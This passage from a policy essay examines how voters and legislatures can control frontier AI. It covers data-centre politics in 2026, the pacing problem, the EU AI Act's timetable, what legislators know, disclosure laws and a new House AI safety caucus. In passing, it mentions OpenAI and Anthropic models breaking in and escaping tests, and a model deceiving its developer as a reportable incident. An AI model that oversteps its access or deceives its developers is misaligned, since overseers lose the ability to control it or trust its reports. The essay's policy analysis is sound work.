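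Campaigns talked about AI in similar terms. Tech Oversight found messages about technology in 136 races for Congress and governor, and the most common ones blamed Big Tech and data centres for high living costs or corruption. A few candidates warned about the dangers of AI. The figure of 136 overstates how much voters heard about AI, because the search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety", which can refer to much older concerns.

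Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has a different interpretation. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods to AI. The exit poll gives him some support, since people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see or vote on. Even if he is right, officials can answer most of the complaints by blocking a data centre or lowering energy bills.

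Voters who cared about frontier safety had trouble expressing it by choosing a party. Newsweek found that Republican and Democratic members of Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. A voter who wanted tougher testing of frontier models would have needed to study the individual candidates, who in most districts may have said little about it.

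### Politicians who changed course before the vote

The campaign shows that politicians can respond to voters before losing an election. Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, also changed his position. In Congress, Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need.

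Mansbridge's account of anticipatory representation and Arnold's account of opinions that an opponent could arouse both predict this. Nobody had to lose a seat first, except perhaps the two commissioners in Georgia. This is the best evidence from either year that fear of voters can lead officials to regulate part of the AI industry within months.

But the response was late and incomplete. The campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after Abbott announced his pause, which Hinojosa called a pause "in name only". Husted's bill failed, and all three men lost. Future candidates might conclude that they should change position earlier, or that changing position does not help.

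The conditions for holding a governor to account were also unusually favourable, because a data centre has an address, neighbours and a visible effect on the landscape, and voters can trace its permit to the governor who allowed it. Abbott's reversal is therefore weak evidence that a governor would act early on the testing of frontier models, since a dangerous training run has none of these features.

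### Candidates who ran on AI itself

A few winners had made frontier AI part of their campaigns, and electing such candidates may prove more important here than the threat of defeat. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI. Curi reports that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, though he tied it to jobs and affordability. Scott Wiener, who wrote AI transparency legislation in California, won a House seat in San Francisco. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign and beat Gabe Evans, whom Newsweek classed as a booster.

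Their victories do not prove that voters wanted AI rules. El-Sayed's party already held his seat, San Francisco was certain to elect a Democrat, and Rutinel won during a national landslide.

A larger group of winners supports a federal moratorium on data centres. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had campaigned for one, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They don't say how many candidates who supported a moratorium lost. A national moratorium would be a far stronger control than 40 local measures, because companies could not avoid it by moving to another state, and a long one would limit the computing power that frontier developers have for training new models.

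It is also far from becoming law. The 47 are less than a tenth of Congress. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes even if all 56 of their own senators agreed. Trump, who has been the country's most prominent supporter of data centres, could also veto the bill.

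## How long laws take and how fast AI changes

Even if the new members of Congress who campaigned for AI rules had the votes, a law would take months or years to pass and often longer to take effect, and AI companies would keep building new models in the meantime. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the models change and what the law is meant to control.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it is hard to prevent a technology from doing harm because people can't predict its effects while it is still easy to change. By the time they discover the effects, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult, he wrote in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma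 & Technological Determinism* (2018).

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people learn about a new technology's harms late because the technology is still changing. Its effects become clear only after companies have built it into products and many people use them, and this spread also makes the technology hard to control.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, so the model stays technically easy to control. The difficulty is economic, because businesses that rely on the model will object if a government orders its withdrawal. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't recall the copies, even if it wants to. Collingridge preferred choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly. A legislature that took his advice would be stricter about publishing a model for download than about offering the same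 model through a website.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, gave the name "pacing problem" to the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In his chapter, the law professor Gary Marchant argued that the gap was widening because computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts were reacting more slowly than in earlier decades. One of his examples is American air pollution law. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically but wrote the requirements for meeting the standard as if it would never change, a mistake Congress could have avoided without predicting any new technology.

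### What the doubling times imply

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, which tests AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

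If the horizon doubles every d months, after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The last column below shows the results of both rates for a model that starts with a 16-hour horizon, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Time passed | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | What 16 hours would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years, one term in the US House | 11-fold | 64-fold | 4 working weeks, or half a working year |
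| Four years, one presidential term | 116-fold | 4,096-fold | 11 working months, or 33 working years |
| Five years | 380-fold | 32,768-fold | 3 working years, or 260 working years |

These are extrapolations, and the larger ones are hard to take literally. Nobody knows what a task of 260 working years would look like or how to test a model on one. More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for a series commissioned by governments. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the report calls three paths to 2030 plausible: progress could slow if data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

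Even the present horizon is uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. To measure a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the best models complete most of the longest tasks, testers learn only that the horizon is at least that long. Longer tasks are expensive to add because testers may have to pay a skilled person for days of work to find out how long each one takes.

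The horizon also omits much of what a legislator would want to know. METR's tasks are mostly programming and similar computer work with a clear test of success, so they are weak evidence about jobs that involve negotiation or vague goals. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. Most importantly, the horizon doesn't measure danger. A model that gives one useful answer to someone making a pathogen may do more harm than one that can handle a month of accounting.

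### The EU's AI Act, month by month

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is a useful example of how long a law can take, because its duties take effect in stages over several years.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Negotiators reach a political deal | December 2023 | 31 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
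| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles nine times in 63 months, a 512-fold increase. But the slow process also helped the legislators. The Commission had designed its proposal mainly for systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and had included no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating, so they could add such rules before the Act passed. If they had finished in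 a year and a half, the Act might not have had rules for the models that now worry people most.

More than a third of the 63 months came after the legislators had finished. They had deliberately given companies and authorities time to prepare, but it was not enough for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for these systems, mainly because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. A standard turns a broad duty, such as making a system accurate, into something a company can test. The same difficulty arises in the American debate. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at the Washington panel covered by Keith that lawmakers who want AI audits must first define what an audit would measure.

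The Omnibus passed quickly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) came out on 19 November 2025, and the law entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. The original Act had taken almost five times as long. The Omnibus took effect three days after publication, compared with 20 for the Act, and six days before the August deadline. The law firm Garrigues' briefing, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, called this "the very last minute". The EU can evidently legislate within a year when it faces a fixed deadline, though in this case the pressure was to relieve companies of duties.

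Although the Omnibus relaxed some rules, it rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide. One covers systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus also left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, so frontier developers gained little from the delay.

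The delay could still have a lasting effect on high-risk systems. A company that puts a type and model of system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Another 16 months gives companies more time to release exempt systems, which is roughly what Collingridge feared. AI developers update their products often, so many of these systems may soon lose the exemption, but that depends on which changes the authorities count as significant.

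The timetable also makes it hard for voters to judge the Act by its results. Members of the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and faced an election in June, before any of it applied. The next European election is due in 2029, eight years after the Act was proposed and about ten months after the last postponed duties begin. By then, many of the people who negotiated the Act will have left office.

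### Acting before the evidence arrives

A legislature could start earlier to avoid these delays, but it would then know less about the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it is also risky. An early rule may do nothing about the real danger and still be hard to repeal.

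Collingridge's dilemma is about when people can know a technology's effects and act on them, while the evidence dilemma is about how much proof they should demand before acting. Fast progress makes that harder to decide, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time researchers publish a careful study of it.

Developers have sometimes acted on weak evidence themselves. According to BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislator who proposed the same safeguards as law would have had to persuade colleagues without a known victim to point to. Yet waiting for a victim could be dangerous. BISI also reports that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that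 61.5% of those are fully open-source, so nobody could recall them after the first misuse.

The EU acted on weak evidence when it added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act in 2023, so the AI Office had powers to use soon after the attack on Hugging Face. But it is unclear whether the Act covers that attack, because in 2023 release to customers seemed to negotiators to be the important point to regulate.

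### Whether speed moves power to the executive

If a legislature is too slow to decide, somebody else may decide instead. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (Scheuerman, 2002) argues that the executive is likely to gain most. Liberal thinkers expected legislatures to be slow, because a large group with different opinions needs time to hear them all. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that quick decisions in a legislature are "oftener an evil than a benefit", and he wanted a single president because one person can act faster than many. When the economy and technology change rapidly, people value quick decisions more, so power shifts to the branch they think can make them.

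Scheuerman was writing mainly about how constitutions change, but he saw a similar problem in ordinary laws, which go out of date sooner when society moves faster. He added that only systematic research could show whether speed had made executives more powerful. *SLOMODEMO*, a later research proposal by van Kersbergen, still found that theories of social acceleration lacked causal and empirical precision. Scheuerman also doubted his own premise that executives act faster than legislatures. A modern executive is a collection of competing offices and can take a long time to do simple tasks, while legislators no longer need days of travel to meet or weeks to receive news.

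The Omnibus partly fits his argument. It gave the AI Office sole authority over more of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It also told the Commission to specify where companies may skip some high-risk duties because other product laws protect people equally well. But it took away several of the Commission's powers to write detailed rules. And legislators were waiting for the executive in this case, since the national authorities whose lateness helped cause the postponement are part of it.

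In the United States, the Trump administration acted on AI by executive order while Congress was still debating. It did so to oppose state rules, not to regulate developers. When decisions move from Congress to the president, AI policy becomes harder for voters to control, because they can't vote on it separately from the president's other policies.

### Whether existing law already covers AI

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem is exaggerated. Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and suppress experiments. It recommends relying on the common law, the general rules that judges in countries such as the United States and Britain have built up from individual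 cases. For example, someone injured by a careless AI company could sue it for negligence even if no statute mentioned AI.

This answer works best when a court can identify the victim and money can repair the damage. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but most negligence cases begin after somebody has been hurt. General law therefore mainly provides the first degree of control, which is punishment after harm.

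*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) explains more precisely what it means for law to lag behind technology. Bennett Moses warns against treating the two as runners in a race, since neither has a measurable position. She notes that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal change. Problems arise when a technology lets people do something new. She sorts these problems into four kinds, which the table below applies to AI.

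| Problem | What goes wrong | A possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for a special law | A new activity needs a ban, limits or support | AI systems that make intimate images without consent |
| Uncertainty | People can't tell how an existing rule applies | Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test |
| Poor fit | A rule covers too much or too little | A hacking law that requires intent, when an AI agent breaks in unprompted |
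| Obsolescence | A rule rests on a premise that is no longer true | A threshold based on computing power, if developers learn to build dangerous models with less |

On this account, a duty to report break-ins may still work after the time horizon has doubled many times, while a single new ability can expose a gap in a law passed the month before. A 64-fold rise in the time horizon therefore doesn't make a law 64 times more out of date. Legislatures don't have to solve every problem in the table, because a court can settle how an uncertain rule applies, and an agency can update a threshold if the law allows it. Bennett Moses thinks legislators can't avoid these problems just by writing "technology-neutral" statutes. Such wording can treat today's technologies fairly, but it offers less protection against problems that come with later ones.

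The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images shows how far general law reaches. The Omnibus acknowledges that the same conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law, so prosecutors in some countries could already charge a person who made such an image. The new ban also covers the company that offers the system, even before anyone has used it. The EU needed new legislation to get from the first degree of control to the third, and the ban took effect 28 months after the original Act entered into force.

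### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can move much faster than the EU did. In 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day, and in 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. A legislature could presumably act as fast after an AI disaster, and at that speed even a four-month doubling time would hardly matter.

However, both laws responded to crises that were already under way, and the legislatures saved time by giving the executive broad powers and leaving many decisions to it. The laws therefore support Scheuerman's argument as much as they counter it. Officials also knew roughly how to use these powers, since governments had closed banks and quarantined people before, but no government has yet had to shut down a frontier model that was causing harm across several countries.

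An emergency law could therefore help with the second degree of control, stopping work under way, if the harm unfolds slowly enough to be stopped. It is less likely to set good conditions in advance. The Omnibus, the EU's nearest equivalent to an emergency law for AI, still took 250 days, or about two doublings at the faster rate. Its most urgent task was to change a date, which takes less technical knowledge than deciding how to test a model.

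### Duties that keep up with the technology

Legislators can also make a law last longer by regulating what developers do rather than what their models are like. Marchant called this approach principles-based regulation and proposed it as a remedy for the pacing problem, along with faster rule-making and regular reviews.

The ban on systems that make intimate images works partly in this way, since it depends on whether a company has adequate safeguards. The Omnibus mentions several options, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output, but requires none in particular. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so companies have to do more when better methods appear, without any amendment to the law.

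The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models also focus on conduct. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act still relies on a technical feature, the computing power used in training, to decide who owes these duties, and presumes that they apply above 10^25 operations. That threshold may become outdated, but the Commission can change it without a new Act.

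Broad wording can shorten the debate in parliament but delay the rules afterwards. The high-risk rules also impose broad duties, and companies were waiting for standards that set out what those duties meant in practice. Legislators had left out technical details that would soon be out of date, but somebody still had to write them, and the EU postponed the duties partly because that work was late.

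It also leaves an official to judge whether a company has done enough. For the ban on intimate images, an inspector can check the safeguards by trying to get around them. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe, so enforcing a duty to reduce that risk depends on how well the regulator can tell whether the company has met it.

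## What legislators know and can find out about frontier AI

Legislators who write such a duty, or later ask whether it works, have the same difficulties as the regulator. They may lack the training to understand what a company tells them, such as whether a test result is alarming. The company may also keep information like test results to itself, and then even a legislator with a doctorate in computer science can't assess it.

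Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) attributes the opacity of algorithms to technical illiteracy, corporate secrecy, and the fact that machine-learning systems can be hard to understand even for the people who build them. Developers may also not know what their models are doing. In September 2026, ten House members wrote to the leaders of both parties that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of the attack on Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A disclosure law could not have informed Congress of the attack during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

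Few remedies help with both understanding and secrecy.

| Remedy | Does it help legislators understand AI? | Does it reveal what a company knows? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefings, courses and technically trained staff | Yes | No |
| A parliamentary science office | Yes | Only if it can demand documents |
| A law requiring reports | Only if someone explains them | Yes, for the facts the law lists |
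| Tests by a public body with access to models | Yes, if it reports to the legislature | Yes, for the models it can test |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Sometimes | Yes, for what those employees have seen |
| A subpoena | No | Yes, if legislators know what to ask for |

### What legislators know

Researchers have mostly asked officials for their opinions on AI and have rarely tested what they know. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Many said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, but a majority supported government oversight. In an earlier survey of 690 local officials, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) found that those who said they were familiar with AI approved of more of its uses. People who like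 a technology may overrate how well they understand it, so this is weak evidence that learning about AI makes officials more favourable to it.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In it, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait. Only 129 legislators answered, about 2% of those invited, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building up the government's own AI expertise. Any plan to give legislators better advice may therefore meet partisan opposition, even where both parties want rules.

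The Royal Statistical Society asked 101 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, and 52% correctly answered a quarter. Developers report safety test results as success rates over many attempts, and an MP who gets the coin question wrong will struggle to interpret those rates.

Legislators pay attention when someone offers to explain AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to e-mail more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or just the think tank's background, and presented AI as a matter of either international competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping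 AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They then recorded which offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background message, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more, but offices in legislatures with less staff and money responded less.

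The experiment measured clicks, which show attention, perhaps only a staff member's, but not what anyone learned or how they voted. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer to measuring those effects. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed them on real bills, randomly choosing who received information on which bill. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed him, concludes that lawmakers follow their best-informed colleagues and change position when those colleagues do. If so, a legislature can manage with a few members who understand AI, as long as the others trust them.

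Members' questions give some idea of what they think AI policy covers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third feared that AI might refuse to help the armed forces kill. These are sensible questions about how people use AI, but none concerns how developers train or test a model before release.

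### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own source of technical expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 so that it would depend less on the executive branch for advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. The office had about 140 permanent staff and brought in outside specialists for each study. Its full reports often took more than a year and set out options for Congress without recommending one.

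The office could help even when the facts were secret. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, used classified information to write a paper for the office on space-based missile defence. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Members of Congress could read his judgement without seeing the secrets behind it, which is roughly what they would need for an unreleased AI model. The office's board could also issue subpoenas by majority vote, which might have given the office access to companies' documents.

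Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress's own spending was an early target. Critics said the Office of Technology Assessment worked too slowly to inform votes, duplicated research available elsewhere and favoured Democrats. Its defenders replied that it cost only about $20 million a year and had helped Congress avoid far more expensive mistakes. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again. House appropriators tried to do so in 2019 with $6 million.

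Nothing has fully replaced the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it closed in 1995. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and summarises existing research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has grown from about 50 people to more than 100. Congress has therefore recovered much of the staff it lost, although the GAO team also audits federal science programmes. But the GAO generally cannot demand records from private firms, including AI companies, as it can from federal agencies.

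Britain and Germany kept smaller offices, each with perhaps a dozen or two permanent staff. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings that outside experts review before publication. Its board includes members of both houses and independent scientists. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, founded in 1990, works more like the American one did. The Bundestag's research committee commissions its studies, and a research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office under contract, which gives it some distance from the parties. It can work fast, and published a paper on ChatGPT less than five months after the chatbot appeared. Neither office can make a developer hand over test results, so both depend largely on published research and what experts agree to tell them.

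Governments have put most of their hands-on expertise in the executive rather than the legislature. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Representative Jay Obernolte called it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. A law could give CAISI more continuity, but Congress would still learn from it mainly what the executive chose to share.

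### What developers have to disclose

The EU requires the most disclosure from AI developers. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents ready for the AI Office and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission about them and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, so members of the European Parliament do not automatically see it.

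California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. They must also report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. State legislators receive an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents, starting in 2027. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A break-in that physically harms nobody would be reportable only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

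These laws leave legislators without much of the information they would need to set conditions on development. Developers generally don't have to tell them which models are in training, publish full test results or describe near misses. The ten House members complained in their letter about "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". One bill they wanted passed, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for public reporting on training data, algorithms and the data that models collect in use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. As described there, the bill would help someone studying bias or copyright more than someone investigating a model's escape from a test.

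Companies can publish more than the law requires, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they publish. It lists 100 facts about how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it, and gives the company one point for each fact it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

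Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored different companies and made several of the tests harder. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The October 2026 article *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still used the 2025 edition as the latest.

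A total score can hide the gaps that matter most for safety. A company could gain several points by describing its data suppliers while disclosing nothing about what its agents have done recently. Companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a model that had already seen the questions may look more capable than it is. Only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

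The companies that least want to answer voluntary requests can also ignore them. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index (Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) did not respond to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Legislatures can override trade secrecy. In 2019 Idaho required public access to documents on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, with no exception for trade secrets. Jacobson and colleagues report that the bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. Legislators disagreed about that requirement, so the bill's sponsor dropped it and kept the disclosure rule, which then passed unanimously. Legislators who can't agree on what "safe" means may still agree that companies should disclose their records. But Idaho was the software's customer, an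 advantage that Congress mostly lacks with frontier developers.

### Whether trustworthy signals are enough

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people can make good decisions with very little knowledge if they know whom to believe. A driver at a busy junction, for example, can rely on a traffic light without knowing the speed of every other car. On this view, a senator doesn't need to understand how a model works if she can consult someone who does and has reason to think that person is telling the truth.

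A legislator can have reason to believe a speaker who shares her interests. If their interests conflict, she can still believe the speaker if lying brings a penalty, somebody is likely to check the claim, or the speaker has given up something valuable to make it. Lupia and McCubbins tested this in laboratory experiments in which people guessed the result of a coin toss they couldn't see, after hearing from someone who could. They tended to follow the advice if the adviser gained when they guessed correctly, or if a penalty or a check discouraged lying. Otherwise they tended to ignore it.

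An AI company that finds a serious fault in its new model has a mixed interest. It doesn't want a disaster, but it may gain from hiding the fault and releasing the model before a competitor does. Write G for that gain, v for the chance that somebody finds out, and F for the penalty. Honesty pays only if

v × F > G

If hiding a fault is worth €100 million to a company and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty must exceed €1 billion to deter it. California's fines stop at $1 million per violation, which would be too little even if discovery were certain. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which would be enough if the chance of discovery were above one in six. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the penalty, but only an outside check reliably raises the chance of discovery.

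The condition applies to lies, and a company that stays silent usually isn't lying. A disclosure duty makes omission a punishable violation, so it gives legislators more facts and makes the facts they already receive more believable.

Some statements by AI companies are credible even without such a law. OpenAI and Anthropic damaged their own reputations by disclosing the break-ins, so legislators have good reason to believe that they happened. OpenAI's pause in training was also costly, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a press release would be. But a company can be truthful about a danger and still recommend a rule that mainly burdens its competitors.

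In September 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting, attended mostly by technology executives, and asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. Several of the companies whose executives agreed in principle have since opposed particular bills.

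### Who provides the signals

Most people who lobby Congress on AI work for business. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were all corporations or their trade groups, as were 91 of the top 100. Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate power, also counted lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, so many of these lobbyists had little to do with frontier models. Even so, an official who relies on lobbyists for information will hear mainly from companies with money at stake.

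Legislators who rely on public hearings to learn about AI may hear mostly from industry. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and often described stricter forms of regulation as unworkable or even un-American. However, one of the hearings featured former insiders, whose interests can differ sharply from those of their old employers.

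Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covered 28 hearings and found that Congress moved from talk of a new federal agency towards separate rules for specific harms. Chamber of Progress is an industry group that may have welcomed this shift, and its analysis doesn't show whether testimony caused it.

Other committees have relied less on companies. At a House hearing in September 2025 on overriding state AI laws, the Republicans' three witnesses came from two think tanks and a university, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). All three favoured overriding the state laws, so choosing witnesses from outside the companies did not produce a range of views.

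University researchers could be the most useful source, because both parties trust them on some questions. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI, but both parties ranked academics second on average on ethical and social questions. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance had no academic witnesses and passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. The two bills differed in other ways, so the witnesses may not explain the additional Republican support.

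Legislators may hear less from independent experts over time. A working paper by Dye on congressional witnesses from 1969 to 2021 finds that academics make up a larger share of the experts when an issue is new than after interest groups have produced their own analyses. AI companies are also hiring people who might otherwise check their claims. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of some professors. These hires can also study unreleased models, which they could not do from a university.

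Lupia and McCubbins are probably right that legislators needn't become engineers. But their conditions are hard to meet when outsiders can't check a company's claims and the law barely punishes concealment. Congress would have to pass a law to change that, and write it with much the same information it has now. Idaho's disclosure rule suggests that this is possible.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

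On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched a caucus, an informal group of House members, to work on the risks of advanced AI. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The caucus will draft and endorse bills, keep congressional offices informed, connect them with outside experts and argue publicly for AI safety. After an incident, it plans to bring together developers, independent specialists and officials to brief members and their staff.

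The caucus started with three chairs and 26 other members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, and *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Several members have technical backgrounds. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Bill Foster is a physicist and Ted Lieu studied computer science. If legislators follow well-informed colleagues, as Zelizer's work suggests, these members could influence many votes even if most of the House never learns how a model works. Representatives from either party could also ask someone in their own party.

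The caucus can do much less about secrecy. It has no budget or legal powers of its own, so it can invite OpenAI to a briefing but can't make anyone attend, testify under oath or hand over documents. Lau and colleagues report that it intends to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out what caused an incident. Those contacts may speak more openly in private than at a hearing. But a company that agrees to a briefing can choose what to disclose, and caucus members may hesitate to criticise people whose help they will need next time.

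Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and some caucus members may soon be able to use that power. Zoe Lofgren and Jim Himes were the senior Democrats on the House science and intelligence committees before the election, so they could become chairs when their party takes control in January. The House could also create a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled this out in October, but by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Without a select committee, caucus members who want a company's internal records will have to persuade one of those leaders to demand them.

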